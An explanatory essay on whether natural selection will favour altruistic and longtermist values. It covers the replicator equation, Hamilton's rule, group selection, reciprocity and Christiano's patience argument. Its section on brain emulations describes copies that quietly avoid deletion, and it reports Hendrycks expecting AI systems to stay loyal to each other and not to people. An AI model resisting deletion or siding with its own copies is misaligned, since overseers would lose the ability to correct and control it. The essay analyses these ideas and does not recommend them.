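# Will natural selection favour altruistic and longtermist values in future populations?

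## What it means for selection to act on values

Suppose two groups share a country for several centuries. They start with equal numbers and wealth and differ only in what they care about. Members of one group care about strangers and what happens long after they die, while members of the other care about themselves and the next few years. Both groups raise children, win converts, build up property and found institutions. If one group does these things even slightly faster, it will eventually have most of the people, wealth and influence, and its values will prevail whether or not anyone finds them convincing.

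The question of which group selection would favour also applies to whatever may succeed present-day humans (modified humans, digital minds, AI systems), as long as they keep competing. People disagree about the answer partly over the facts and partly because "fitness" and "altruism" have technical meanings that differ from their everyday ones.

### The three conditions

Selection is the change in a population that occurs because some variants persist or are copied more than others and pass on their traits. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, and a population changes as long as all three hold. Individuals must differ (variation), the different types must survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents (inheritance).

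Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture rather than genes. Selection also doesn't require a fight over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. "Competition" in this literature can include such differences in reproduction without any conflict.

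Many things besides organisms therefore meet the conditions, at least roughly:

| | What varies | How traits pass on | Why some variants spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Versions of a gene | Biological reproduction | Their bearers leave more surviving offspring |
| Customs | Rules about marriage, work or giving | Teaching and imitation | More people adopt them, or their followers raise more children |
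| Fortunes | Owners' habits of saving, spending and giving | Bequests, trusts, the upbringing of heirs | Some owners earn more or spend less |
| Firms | Policies and working culture | Routines, training of new staff, imitation by rivals | Some firms grow while others go bankrupt |
| AI models | Skills, goals and dispositions | Copying of the model; reuse of its data and design | Users and developers adopt some models and drop others |

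Fitness, defined broadly enough to cover everything in the table, is the rate at which a variant persists or is copied, whether it is a gene, a custom, a fortune or an AI system. This definition includes cases where variants persist at different rates but are never copied. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) considered a population in which one type dies off faster than another and nobody reproduces, and was inclined to call this only part of natural selection. Fortunes and firms often survive or fail in this way, without being copied. Bankruptcy can change how common existing values are among firms, but without some form of copying it cannot build up new values step by step.

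Godfrey-Smith also corrected the conditions in ways that matter for values. Lewontin's 1970 wording required fitness itself to be heritable, which is too strong. If tall people have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. Parents and offspring need only be more alike than a random pair from the two generations. How fast individuals reproduce also matters, not just how many offspring they have. Suppose two types of cell both split in two, one every day and the other every second day. Each cell has exactly two offspring, but after ten days a single cell of the fast type has become 1,024 cells and a single cell of the slow type has become 32.

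Whether selection favours a trait, such as a value, also depends on the environment and on which rivals it competes with. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, a molecule that can multiply in a simple chemical mixture. An ordinary strain and a mutant strain both doubled every minute. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, the mutant took 2.0 minutes to double and the ordinary strain took 4.1. By the same reasoning, generosity might increase fitness in a village where everyone knows who gave what, and greatly reduce it in an anonymous market.

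Selection can act in opposite directions at once. In a fungus that Lewontin discusses, a mutant particle spreads inside the cell at the expense of the normal kind, but organisms with only the mutant die. Similarly, genetic selection could work against a preference for small families while cultural selection favours it, if people with few children have more time and money to influence others.

### The replicator equation

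The arithmetic of shares is simple. Write $p_i$ for group $i$'s share of the population (or of its wealth), $g_i$ for the group's growth rate, and $\bar g$ for the average growth rate, with each group counted in proportion to its share. Then

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(g_i - \bar g).$$

A group's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its growth rate exceeds the population average. A group that grows more slowly than average loses share, however fast it grows in absolute terms.

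The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives a generation-by-generation version of this. If group $i$ has share $p_i$ of the population, each of its members leaves $W_i$ copies, and the average member of the population leaves $\bar W$, the group's new share is $p_i' = p_i W_i/\bar W$. Its share therefore changes by $p_i(W_i - \bar W)/\bar W$, and for small steps this becomes a differential equation of the same kind as the one above. The entry leaves open whether the copies are children or converts, because the mathematics is the same.

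Now suppose one group's wealth grows by 2 per cent a year and the other's by 1 per cent. If they start with equal wealth, average growth in the first year is 1.5 per cent and the faster group's share rises from 50 to about 50.25 per cent, too small a change to notice. The table shows that group's share over time, both from an equal start and from a start as a tiny minority.

| Years | Share after starting at 50% | Share after starting at 1% |
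|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 2.6% |
| 200 | 88% | 6.8% |
| 300 | 95% | 16% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 58% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 99.5% |

After 500 years the slower group is about 145 times as rich as at the start, but holds less than 1 per cent of the total. The calculation assumes that the gap in growth rates lasts for centuries and that each group keeps its values throughout. Real populations may satisfy neither assumption.

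### Altruism, benevolence and the long term

Biological altruism is behaviour that raises another's fitness while lowering one's own, whatever the motive. Having altruistic values means caring about the welfare of others for its own sake, whatever the effect on fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that either can occur without the other. A sterile worker ant is an extreme biological altruist, since it spends its life tending the queen and her young and leaves no offspring, but it presumably has no intentions at all. Conversely, parents who love their children for the children's own sake have altruistic values, and by looking after the children well they may leave more descendants than parents who only pretend to care. Evolution can produce sincere concern for others wherever it is the most reliable way to get them looked after.

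Selection acts on a value only through what its holders do, and people with very different values sometimes do the same things. So even if selection works against biological altruism in some setting, altruistic values won't necessarily decline there.

Longtermist values give great weight to what happens in the distant future, but this does not by itself imply benevolence. A ruler who would starve living subjects so that the dynasty might still reign in ten thousand years has longtermist values and very little kindness. Conversely, a nurse who is devoted to today's patients but never thinks about the distant future is benevolent without being longtermist. An argument that longtermists will come to dominate therefore does not establish what they will want for the distant future.

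A value can be favoured by selection without being good, as a small model from the encyclopedia's entry on altruism shows. Individuals meet in pairs. Two altruists get 11 units of fitness each, and two selfish individuals get 5 each. When an altruist meets a selfish partner, the altruist gets nothing and the partner gets 20. If half the population starts out altruistic and pairs form at random, altruists average 5.5 units and selfish individuals 12.5. By the replicator rule, the altruists' share then drops from 50 to about 31 per cent in one generation and keeps falling towards zero, and average fitness falls with it. Selection leads to a population with 5 units each, whereas a population of altruists would have 11, so everyone ends up worse off even by the narrow measure of reproductive success. Other models have better outcomes, but even in those, a value's spread does not show that it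 is good.

### Faithful and lossy inheritance

Any resemblance between parents' and children's values beyond chance is enough for selection to begin. How far it goes depends on how faithfully values pass from one generation to the next, and human children copy their parents' values poorly.

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, had 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, and their parents, rate how closely they resembled short portraits of people with different priorities. For benevolence, defined as caring for the people around one, the correlation between parent and child ranged from −0.02 for fathers and sons to 0.19 for mothers and daughters, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation between identical twins was 0.50. Across the study's eight values, after correction for measurement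 error, genes accounted for about a third of the differences between children, and experiences that family members do not share accounted for about half. Transmission from parents through upbringing rather than genes accounted for roughly 1 per cent. Young children tend to answer questionnaires inconsistently, which will have lowered the raw correlations.

Results for adults are not very different, though. *Preparing Kids for Capitalism* (Doepke and Klasing, 2026) compared grown children with their parents in a long-running German household survey. For each additional point parents scored on willingness to take risks, their children scored about 0.26 points higher. For patience, the figure in West German families was 0.22 among children born before 1985 and 0.16 among those born later. In East German families, it was close to zero for the older group, who had been raised largely by state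 nurseries and schools.

In an experiment with 542 families in rural Bangladesh, *Economic Preferences across Generations and Family Clusters* (Chowdhury, Sutter and Zimmermann, 2022) found that attitudes to risk, time and other people persist substantially from both parents to their children. This is good evidence that Lewontin's inheritance condition holds for human preferences. But a correlation that is substantial by the standards of social science can still be far from exact copying. If the coefficient is 0.2 and the people who have the most children are more patient than their contemporaries, the next generation becomes more patient by only about a fifth as much as it would under exact copying.

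Such slippage is called value drift, an unintended change in values from one generation, copy or version to the next. Suppose that a generation lasts 25 years and that in each generation a tenth of the heirs in each of the two groups above adopt the other group's values, bringing their wealth with them. The faster-growing group's share then settles at about 70 per cent instead of approaching 100 per cent, because its losses to the other group cancel its gains from faster growth. If only one heir in a hundred switches, its share settles at about 96 per cent.

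Parents sometimes deliberately make their children less like themselves, which weakens selection in the same way as drift. After German reunification, the link between parents' and children's willingness to take risks fell from 0.23 to 0.16 in East German families. Doepke and Klasing conclude that these parents were deliberately preparing their children for a market economy. Consistent with this, the decline was concentrated among the more educated and more involved parents. Institutions can also lose their founders' values. A charitable foundation outlives its founder only by hiring, and the people it hires bring the values of the population they come from.

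Unlike a human child, every copy of an AI model starts with the same dispositions as the original, because it has exactly the same parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Selection among such systems could therefore act on their values directly, with very little of the loss that slows it in human families. But selection also needs variation, which has to come from elsewhere because identical copies lack it. Possible sources include rival developers and later retraining. Values can also drift in each round of training that produces a new version of a model, much as they can in each human childhood.

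### The main answers

Most evolutionary biologists hold that biological altruism spreads only under fairly narrow conditions, such as the one in Hamilton's rule, which weighs the helper's reproductive loss against its relatives' gain. Some argue, more hopefully, that selection favours patience, meaning a low discount rate on future outcomes, because people who care about the distant future will save, plan and compete for influence over it. Pessimists expect long competition to eliminate every value that puts its holders at a disadvantage, including concern for others and for posterity. Some think commercial and military rivalry will breed selfish AI systems, while others think human choice among systems will breed helpful ones. Others doubt that selection will have time to determine which values prevail, since a dominant power or a general agreement might stop it.

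## How far kinship, group competition and reciprocity favour altruism

In the model of altruists and selfish individuals who meet at random, altruists fell from 50 to about 31 per cent of the population in one generation. If 60 per cent of meetings instead pair individuals of the same type and the rest happen at random, altruists average 8.8 units of fitness and selfish individuals 8.0, so the altruists' share rises to about 52 per cent. The altruists are as generous as before, but more of what they give goes to other altruists.

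Most biologists think altruism spreads only when its benefits fall disproportionately on those who share the trait. Kinship, division into groups and repeated interactions can all produce that bias, but each also limits who gets help.

### Hamilton's rule

The British biologist Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, developed the mathematics for relatives. Suppose altruists make up a share $p$ of a population, and each gives a partner $b$ extra offspring at a cost of $c$ offspring of its own. With probability $r$ the partner is certain to be of the same type as the giver, and with probability $1-r$ the partner is a random draw from the population. An altruist's partner is then also an altruist with probability $r+(1-r)p$, while a non-altruist's partner is an altruist with probability $(1-r)p$. If everyone has $w_0$ offspring before any helping, the average fitness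 of altruists and non-altruists is

$$w_A = w_0 - c + b\,[r+(1-r)p], \qquad w_N = w_0 + b\,(1-r)p.$$

The difference between them is $rb - c$, so altruists gain share exactly when

$$rb > c.$$

This is Hamilton's rule. Here $r$ is relatedness, which measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the actor's heritable trait. If the actor inherited a gene from one parent, a full sibling has a one in two chance of having inherited the same copy. Otherwise the sibling's copy is effectively a random draw from the population, so $r$ is 1/2. It is 1/4 for half-siblings, who share only one parent, and 1/8 for first cousins. The table applies the rule to an act that leaves the actor with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more.

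| Recipient | $r$ | $rb$ | Does selection favour helping? | Smallest benefit that repays a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 1 | 3 | Yes | Just over 1 |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 1.5 | Yes | Just over 2 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | 0.75 | No | Just over 4 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.375 | No | Just over 8 |
| Random member of the population | 0 | 0 | No | None is large enough |

Kin selection of this kind can operate widely even when no individual recognises its relatives. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* describes an example that the statistician and geneticist Fisher gave before Hamilton's paper. A young bird that bites into a foul-tasting caterpillar learns to avoid similar ones, and because the caterpillars live in broods, the victim's siblings get most of the protection.

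Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, point out that offspring are easy to miscount because an altruist among altruistic siblings both gives and receives help. Suppose $b$ is 1.5 and $c$ is 1. If each extra offspring counts once, the altruist's balance is $0.75 - 1$, and altruism declines. Crediting the altruist with both the help it gives and the help it gets makes the balance $1.5 - 1$, which wrongly predicts that altruism spreads. Wild and West direct this criticism at a rival measure from the biologists Fromhage and Jennions, who know of the problem and offer a correction. Wild and West reply that where the measure has given right answers, two errors have cancelled out.

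For values that spread by teaching, the relevant $r$ is similarity in the value itself, which can differ greatly from genetic relatedness. A member of a religious order may be more closely related in this sense to a fellow member than to a sibling who left the order. Parents and children may be only distantly related in this sense. In the German twin study by Kandler and colleagues, the correlation between parents and children in benevolence never exceeded 0.19. If that figure is roughly the right $r$, helping one's child would spread benevolence only when the benefit was more than five times the cost, although a smaller benefit might still be enough to spread one's genes.

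### When relatives compete with one another

In many species the young settle near where they were born, so neighbours tend to be relatives. In 1992 the mathematician Peter Taylor showed that selection does not favour helping whoever lives nearby in the simplest model of such a population, even though Hamilton's rule seems to favour it. *Kin selection of time travel* explains that staying near home raises relatedness among neighbours but also makes relatives compete with one another for the same places, and that these two effects cancel exactly.

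An example shows how this happens. Each of many islands has room for ten breeders. Of the young, 90 per cent stay on their island and 10 per cent move to others. An altruist gives up one offspring so that the island's residents, itself included, have three more between them. Write $n$ for the number of breeders, $s$ for the fraction of young that stay, and $R$ for the average relatedness between the altruist and a resident, again including the altruist itself. Two random draws from an island pick the same individual with probability $1/n$. Otherwise the two are related only if both were born there, which has probability $s^2$, and in that case their parents were as closely related as any two draws from the generation before. So

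$$R = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,s^2 R,$$

which gives 0.37 for this island. Three extra young at a relatedness of 0.37 are worth 1.11 to the altruist, more than the one it gave up.

But the island still has only ten places. The altruist's act has produced two additional young overall, of which 90 per cent stay, and 90 per cent of the competitors they push out are natives too. About 1.6 native young therefore lose a place, at a relatedness of 0.37 each. That is a loss of 0.60, and the altruist's balance becomes $1.11 - 1 - 0.60 = -0.49$. The general condition is

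$$-c + bR - s^2(b-c)R > 0,$$

and substituting the value of $R$ reduces it to $b/n > c$, whatever fraction of the young stay at home. Helping spreads only if the helper's own share of the benefit covers its cost, in which case it is not altruism at all.

The cancellation depends on the young leaving at the same rate however crowded their birthplace is. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* drops that assumption. If the young leave crowded places more readily, selection favours altruism, because the extra offspring it produces leave and compete with strangers. Selection works against altruism even more strongly if they leave crowded places less readily. When the tendency to leave can evolve in Taylor's model, individuals come to leave crowded places more, and the additional competition among kin disappears.

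A community of people with generous values faces the same constraint. If its members can prosper only at one another's expense, because they share a fixed stock of land or jobs, their generosity doesn't make their values more common in the world. It can if they are able to found new settlements or buy out less cooperative neighbours.

### Selection between groups

Darwin suggested that groups with many altruists might outcompete groups with few, even though selfish individuals do better within each group. An example shows how both can happen at once. Two groups have 100 members each, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20. Everyone starts with a fitness of 10. Each altruist loses 1 unit of fitness and adds 5 units, which the whole group shares equally.

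| | Group with 80 altruists | Group with 20 altruists | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each member | 4 | 1 | |
| Fitness of an altruist | 13 | 10 | |
| Fitness of a non-altruist | 14 | 11 | |
| Offspring of altruists | 1,040 | 200 | 1,240 |
| Offspring of non-altruists | 280 | 880 | 1,160 |
| Altruists' share, before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Altruists' share, after | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

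Altruists become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because the group with most of the altruists produces 1,320 offspring and the other only 1,080.

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, separates the two effects. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, gives it in its basic form for individuals. Applied to groups of equal size, it reads

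$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar p = \mathrm{Cov}(W_g, P_g) + \mathrm{E}(W_g\,\Delta P_g).$$

Here $\bar w$ is average fitness in the whole population, $\Delta\bar p$ is the change in the altruists' overall share, $P_g$ is their share of group $g$, and $W_g$ is that group's average fitness. The covariance is positive when groups with more altruists leave more offspring. The other term averages the changes in the altruists' share within groups, giving more weight to groups with more offspring. In the example, the covariance is 0.36 and the other term is −0.16, so their sum is 0.20. Dividing this by the average fitness of 12 gives a rise of 0.0167 in the altruists' overall share, from 50 to about 51.7 per cent.

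The covariance depends on how much the groups differ, and mixing reduces those differences. If both groups had 50 altruists, every altruist would have a fitness of 11.5 and everyone else 12.5, and the altruists' share would fall to 47.9 per cent. Altruists also lose ground overall with much less mixing. If 13 randomly chosen members of each group swap places before any helping begins, the groups become about 72 and 28 per cent altruist, which is already too similar for altruists to gain. When groups of 100 form at random, they differ only slightly by chance and $r$ is only 0.01, so altruists would have to add more than 100 units of fitness for every unit they gave up.

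Altruists also lose out eventually when groups never exchange members. The more altruistic of two isolated groups grows faster for a while, but altruists keep losing share within it until non-altruists take over there too. Altruism lasts only if some process keeps creating groups with many altruists, such as groups splitting unevenly or the best groups repeatedly replacing the worst. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) recounts how critics in the 1960s, chiefly George Williams and John Maynard Smith, listed similar requirements: small groups, little migration, high relatedness within groups, and whole groups dying out or multiplying at different rates. Many biologists concluded that group selection would rarely matter.

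Culture may relax one of these requirements. If immigrants adopt the customs of the place they move to, groups' values can stay different even when people migrate freely. Mixing destroys the effect only when migrants keep their old values.

### Whether kin selection and group selection are one process

The numbers in the two-group case also satisfy Hamilton's rule. An altruist's group-mates, again including itself, are more likely than average to be altruists, and this excess gives an $r$ of 0.36. With $b$ at 5 and $c$ at 1, $rb - c$ is 0.8, which leads to the same rise of 1.67 percentage points. Many theorists conclude that kin selection and group selection are two ways of describing the same process.

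The debate became heated after Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) attacked the kin-selection account in *The evolution of eusociality*. In eusocial species, such as ants and termites, some adults largely give up reproducing and raise the young of others. The kin-selection account rests on inclusive fitness, which adds up an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. Wilson had earlier been one of its main proponents, as Woodford (2019) notes in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*.

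Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson argued that inclusive fitness works only if effects add up, individuals interact in pairs and the population has one of a few special structures. In many models cooperation spreads when some quantity exceeds $c/b$, but that quantity is usually not relatedness, so they claimed that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds". They also argued against the older idea that so many ants, bees and wasps are eusocial because sisters in these groups have a relatedness of 3/4. Termites and mole rats are eusocial without this unusual relatedness, and some 70,000 species of parasitic wasps and their allies have it but include no known cases of eusociality. In their alternative account, eusociality starts with a defensible nest within reach of food, and close relatedness in colonies is mostly a consequence.

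In a reply with 137 signatories, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011) rejected nearly all of this. They argued that the theory needs none of the assumptions attributed to it, which belong to particular simplified models. As evidence of its predictive success, they said it had explained up to 96 per cent of the variation in sex ratios in comparisons across species, whereas evolutionary and ecological studies explain about 5 per cent on average. They added that eusociality has evolved only in monogamous lineages, where workers raise full siblings.

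Later exchanges narrowed the disagreement a little. In *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, Liao, Rong and Queller (2015) examined a wider range of models like the 2010 one and found that its three new conclusions were essentially false and that relatedness did matter. Nowak and Allen (2015) objected in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality* that the new models covered situations irrelevant to how eusociality evolved. In *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) noted that their opponents now denied ever having called relatedness unimportant. Their opponents still argued that other factors decide the outcome once relatedness is high and constant, but Queller and colleagues observed that this already follows from Hamilton's rule.

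Van Veelen proposes a way to settle the dispute. Both camps accept the classical rule when costs and benefits are linear and independent of each other. More general rules, with extra terms, cover other cases, such as when two helpers together achieve more than twice what one does. Each of these rules is an algebraic identity that holds for any data, so the fact that it holds does not show that its $b$ and $c$ measure real effects. They do so only in the rule that matches how fitness depends on behaviour. Martins and Nomura found 68 studies that discuss whether the two approaches are equivalent. Of these, 12 affirmed it outright, 3 rejected it, and 53 said that it depends on the case or that equal mathematics need not mean equal explanations.

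Little of this dispute affects the prospects of altruistic values, because nobody in it argues that costly help given at random across a population will spread.

### Reciprocity

Help can also reach unrelated individuals if they return it later, an idea that biologists owe to Robert Trivers. Suppose two people can each give the other $b$ at a cost of $c$ whenever they meet, and after every meeting there is a probability $\delta$ that they will meet again. A reciprocator helps at the first meeting and afterwards does whatever the partner did last time. Two reciprocators each earn $b-c$ per meeting, or $(b-c)/(1-\delta)$ in total. Someone who never helps gets $b$ from a reciprocator once and nothing afterwards. Reciprocating is therefore the better policy when

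$$\frac{b-c}{1-\delta} > b, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta b > c.$$

If helping raises the recipient's fitness by 3 and lowers the helper's by 1, reciprocity can favour helping as long as the two have a more than one in three chance of meeting again.

In indirect reciprocity, third parties return the help. Suppose people help everyone except those they know to have refused help to others, and they know a given person's record with probability $q$. Someone who always helps gains $b-c$ per round. Someone who never helps gains $(1-q)b$, because people who don't know their record still help them. Always helping therefore gains more when $qb > c$. Both conditions have the form of Hamilton's rule, with the chance that help is returned in place of relatedness.

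Under these conditions, an established custom of helping can withstand people who take and never give. The conditions don't explain how the custom begins, since a lone reciprocator among people who never help loses $c$ at each first meeting and gets nothing back. The behaviour also isn't biologically altruistic over a lifetime, because helpers gain more than they lose. Reciprocity can still favour altruistic values if people who really care about their partners reciprocate more reliably than people who calculate each favour.

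Towards anyone who cannot repay, $\delta$ is zero and no benefit is large enough. That excludes most animals, very poor strangers in other countries, and everyone not yet born. Someone who gives up income now to protect people living in 300 years will never receive anything from them. (One's own descendants are a separate case, because they inherit one's genes.)

Indirect reciprocity does slightly better, because contemporaries can reward a person for helping people who can't return the favour. They may admire a donor who endows a forest for posterity and prefer to do business with him or her. But they can reward only what they notice and approve of, and their reward doesn't depend on whether posterity benefits. A donor may therefore get a great deal of credit for a useless monument and none for quietly lowering a remote risk. A society could sustain a custom of honouring care for the future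 in this way, just as it could sustain one of honouring costly pilgrimages.

In *Altruism*, an anthropology dissertation, Caleiro (2021) is more hopeful, arguing that altruism is a feasible strategy that can be scaled up with the help of "evolutionary and technological nudges". But Caleiro also observes that many accounts attribute altruism within groups to conflict between groups.

### Altruism and war

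The best-known account of this kind is Choi and Bowles's *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), which simulated 20 groups of hunter-gatherers, each with 26 members of breeding age. Every individual is either altruistic or not, and either "parochial" (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. Altruists contribute to a common good. Each contribution produces twice as much benefit as the altruist gives up, but the benefit is shared among all 26 members, so each altruist would do better by contributing nothing. Parochial individuals forgo the gains that tolerant ones get from peaceful dealings with other groups. Altruism and parochialism therefore both lower an individual's fitness within the group.

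In each generation every group meets another. The chance that the meeting is hostile rises with the number of parochial individuals on either side. Only parochial altruists fight, since parochial non-altruists will not risk their lives for the group and tolerant altruists are not hostile to outsiders. Evenly matched groups avoid battle, so the probability that a hostile meeting turns into war equals the gap between the two groups' shares of fighters. A gap of 20 percentage points means a 20 per cent chance of war. In a war 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger side wins with a 20-point gap, half of the losing group's survivors die too, and the winners' children fill the vacant places.

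The simulated populations spent most of their time in either a peaceful or a warlike state. In the peaceful state, about 4 per cent of individuals were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds of individuals were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. Populations sometimes moved from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Neither altruism nor parochialism could spread without the other, because wars required both hostility to start them and altruists willing to fight.

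Choi and Bowles deliberately designed their model to make it difficult for altruism to evolve. Groups can grow only by conquest, so competition among neighbours cancels the benefits of helping, as in Taylor's result. War overcomes this by giving the winners other groups' land. An individual still loses by fighting, even after sharing in the spoils. But the losing groups usually contain fewer parochial altruists, so the trait spreads at the expense of those who lack it.

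The assumptions are not extreme. A quarter of each generation migrates, and in the warlike condition war kills 3.6 per cent of the population per generation, less than a third of Bowles's earlier estimate from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. But larger groups or more migration reduce both war and altruism, and the groups in the model are far smaller than any modern state. Choi and Bowles say that no one has found genes of the kind they assume. They show only that such genes could have spread together, and they note that teaching can redirect or override human hostility to outsiders.

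If this is how human altruism arose, selection favoured it together with a readiness to kill strangers. The simulation also included altruists who treat outsiders as well as they treat insiders, and they stayed rare in both conditions.

### From cells in a body to copies of a mind

Altruism is most complete where relatedness is highest. A skin cell works and dies without contributing descendants to the next generation, but the cells that produce eggs or sperm carry almost exactly the same genes and pass them on. Biologists class the origin of such bodies as a major transition, in which things that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes fraternal transitions, which unite relatives, as when cells formed bodies, from egalitarian ones, which unite unrelated partners, as when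 different microbes merged to form complex cells. Unrelated partners need some way other than kinship to align their reproductive interests, so that neither can multiply at the other's expense.

A calculation by Wild and West shows why genetically identical relatives are a special case. Suppose a queen has $f$ offspring with a worker's help. If the worker could take the queen's place, it would gain $f$ offspring of its own and lose relatives' offspring worth $rf$. The net gain, $f - rf$, is positive whenever relatedness $r$ is below 1, so workers and queen in an ordinary insect colony have conflicting interests over who breeds. At $r = 1$ the net gain is zero, and it makes no evolutionary difference which of them reproduces.

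Digital minds could form groups whose members start out identical. A whole brain emulation, for example, is hypothetical software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job, and anyone with the hardware could copy it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to be deleted for the group's aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general and compared such groups to social insects.

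Much of Shulman's case is economic. An employer could save an emulation while it is rested and focused, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output several times over. A group could also test teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best pupils as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Emulations that minded being deleted would resist all this. In a competitive market, owners would keep copying emulations until wages barely covered hardware rent. Even a modest advantage would then let the self-sacrificing groups outbid everyone else for computing power.

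Shulman applies the same reasoning to war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy a rival, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. This would be a catastrophe for a society of individuals who value their own lives, but a superorganism could regard it as a larger version of its daily deletions. It could soon replace the lost members, using the spoils of war to build hardware for them. A country that banned superorganisms might therefore fall behind one that allowed them, economically or militarily.

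This argument depends on copies being willing to be deleted as well as on their relatedness, since identical copies of a selfish person might still fight for survival. Shulman thinks that several outlooks would produce this willingness. Some people already think that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, so that being replaced by a copy made last night is no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Selection among emulations would then favour copies of these people, and their numbers would grow.

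The resulting altruism extends only to the group. In Hamilton's terms, measured against a population of other lineages, copies have a relatedness of $r = 1$ to one another and zero to those lineages. Copies in such a group would sacrifice themselves for whatever the original person wanted, whether kind or cruel. Shulman therefore recommends choosing early emulations for benevolence, before competition has had time to take effect. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, likewise expects that kinship among AI systems would make them loyal to each other and not to people.

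The value of $r$ would also fall below 1, because copies have different experiences from the moment they start running, and some will change their minds about dying for the group. What matters is whether the other copies share that change, however alike they are otherwise. A copy that quietly avoids deletion still gets all the benefits of its siblings' sacrifices without making any itself. If such a variant starts as one copy in a million and multiplies 10 per cent faster per round of copying than the loyal ones, it makes up half of the population after about 145 rounds.

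Cancer is an example of this problem within the body. A lineage of cells stops restraining its growth and multiplies at the body's expense. Normally the lineage dies with its host, and the next body starts afresh from a single fertilised cell. This safeguard sometimes fails, and Rainey describes cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish whose cells pass from one animal to another and have become long-lived lineages that evolve in their own right.

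Shulman's remedy resembles the fresh start from a single cell. Each copy runs for a short time, and then the group deletes it and starts another from the same saved state, so that changes in values never accumulate. The group would also give copies psychological tests and inspect their software directly. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the benefits would outweigh the losses. Copies doing different jobs learn different things, he objects, and it may be impossible to merge what they have learned back into one mind. Resetting the copies would discard that learning. A group that runs only one version would have to use whichever emulation is best on average, and would lose to specialists at each task.

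Hanson also points out that in both evolved species and human organisations, values agree closely mainly at small scales, more within a single brain than within a family, and more within a firm than within a nation. Emulations could also coordinate without shared values. An emulation could agree before being copied that each copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware, and ordinary contracts and property rights would then produce most of the coordination that Shulman attributes to devotion. Hanson accepts that workers who do similar jobs will often be copies of one intensively trained emulation and will therefore coordinate somewhat better, but he sees no reason to expect the same across a whole civilisation.

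## The argument that selection favours those who care about the distant future

In a 2013 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that concern for people not yet born can spread even though they cannot repay anyone who helps them. He reasoned that people who care about the distant future will do more than others to gain control of it. He expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

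In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) reconstructs the argument as having three premises. The first is that people who care most about the future will have disproportionate influence over it. The second is that their values are, on the whole, only modestly worse than Christiano's. The third is that the future will be good if people with such values have most of the influence.

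### From survival to patience

Almost any aim that concerns the future gives its holder the same things to do first. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of herself. If the first spent everything on making people happy now, the second would take over the universe unopposed. Both will therefore stay alive, gather resources, defend them, and leave most of the spending for later. Selection therefore has nothing to choose between these two. (This idea later became known as the strategy-stealing assumption.)

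Evolution has not been neutral in this way so far, and Christiano offered two reasons. First, animals, including humans, seldom reason backwards from a distant goal. They follow drives such as hunger and fear, so selection favoured those whose drives happened to make them multiply. Similarly, an organisation that values growth for its own sake can expand aggressively, while one that ought to grow for the sake of a cause struggles to do so without compromising that cause. Second, humans pass on their values badly.

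Agents that planned well and chose their successors' values would escape both limits, and Christiano thought machine intelligence might make such agents possible. Each generation would then reflect the values of the people in the previous generation who had tried hardest to shape it. Patient investors would end up with most of the wealth. Some people would have more children to influence posterity, and people who cared about government a century ahead would use their political influence on that rather than the next election. In Christiano's words, "What natural selection selects for is patience." Wishes about one's own life would gradually lose influence, because people who care only about their own lives have no reason to invest in a world they will never see.

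Patient people are not necessarily altruistic, so Christiano also had to guess which values would remain once short-term, personal ones had gone. He thought they would resemble the moral views that people profess today. He expected people to disagree about many questions, though less so after reflection. If they bargained successfully, he thought the result might be worse than a future run on his own values by a factor of around 10, but probably not 1,000. He called this an empirical question that he was not well equipped to answer, since most of his evidence came from academics and intellectuals.

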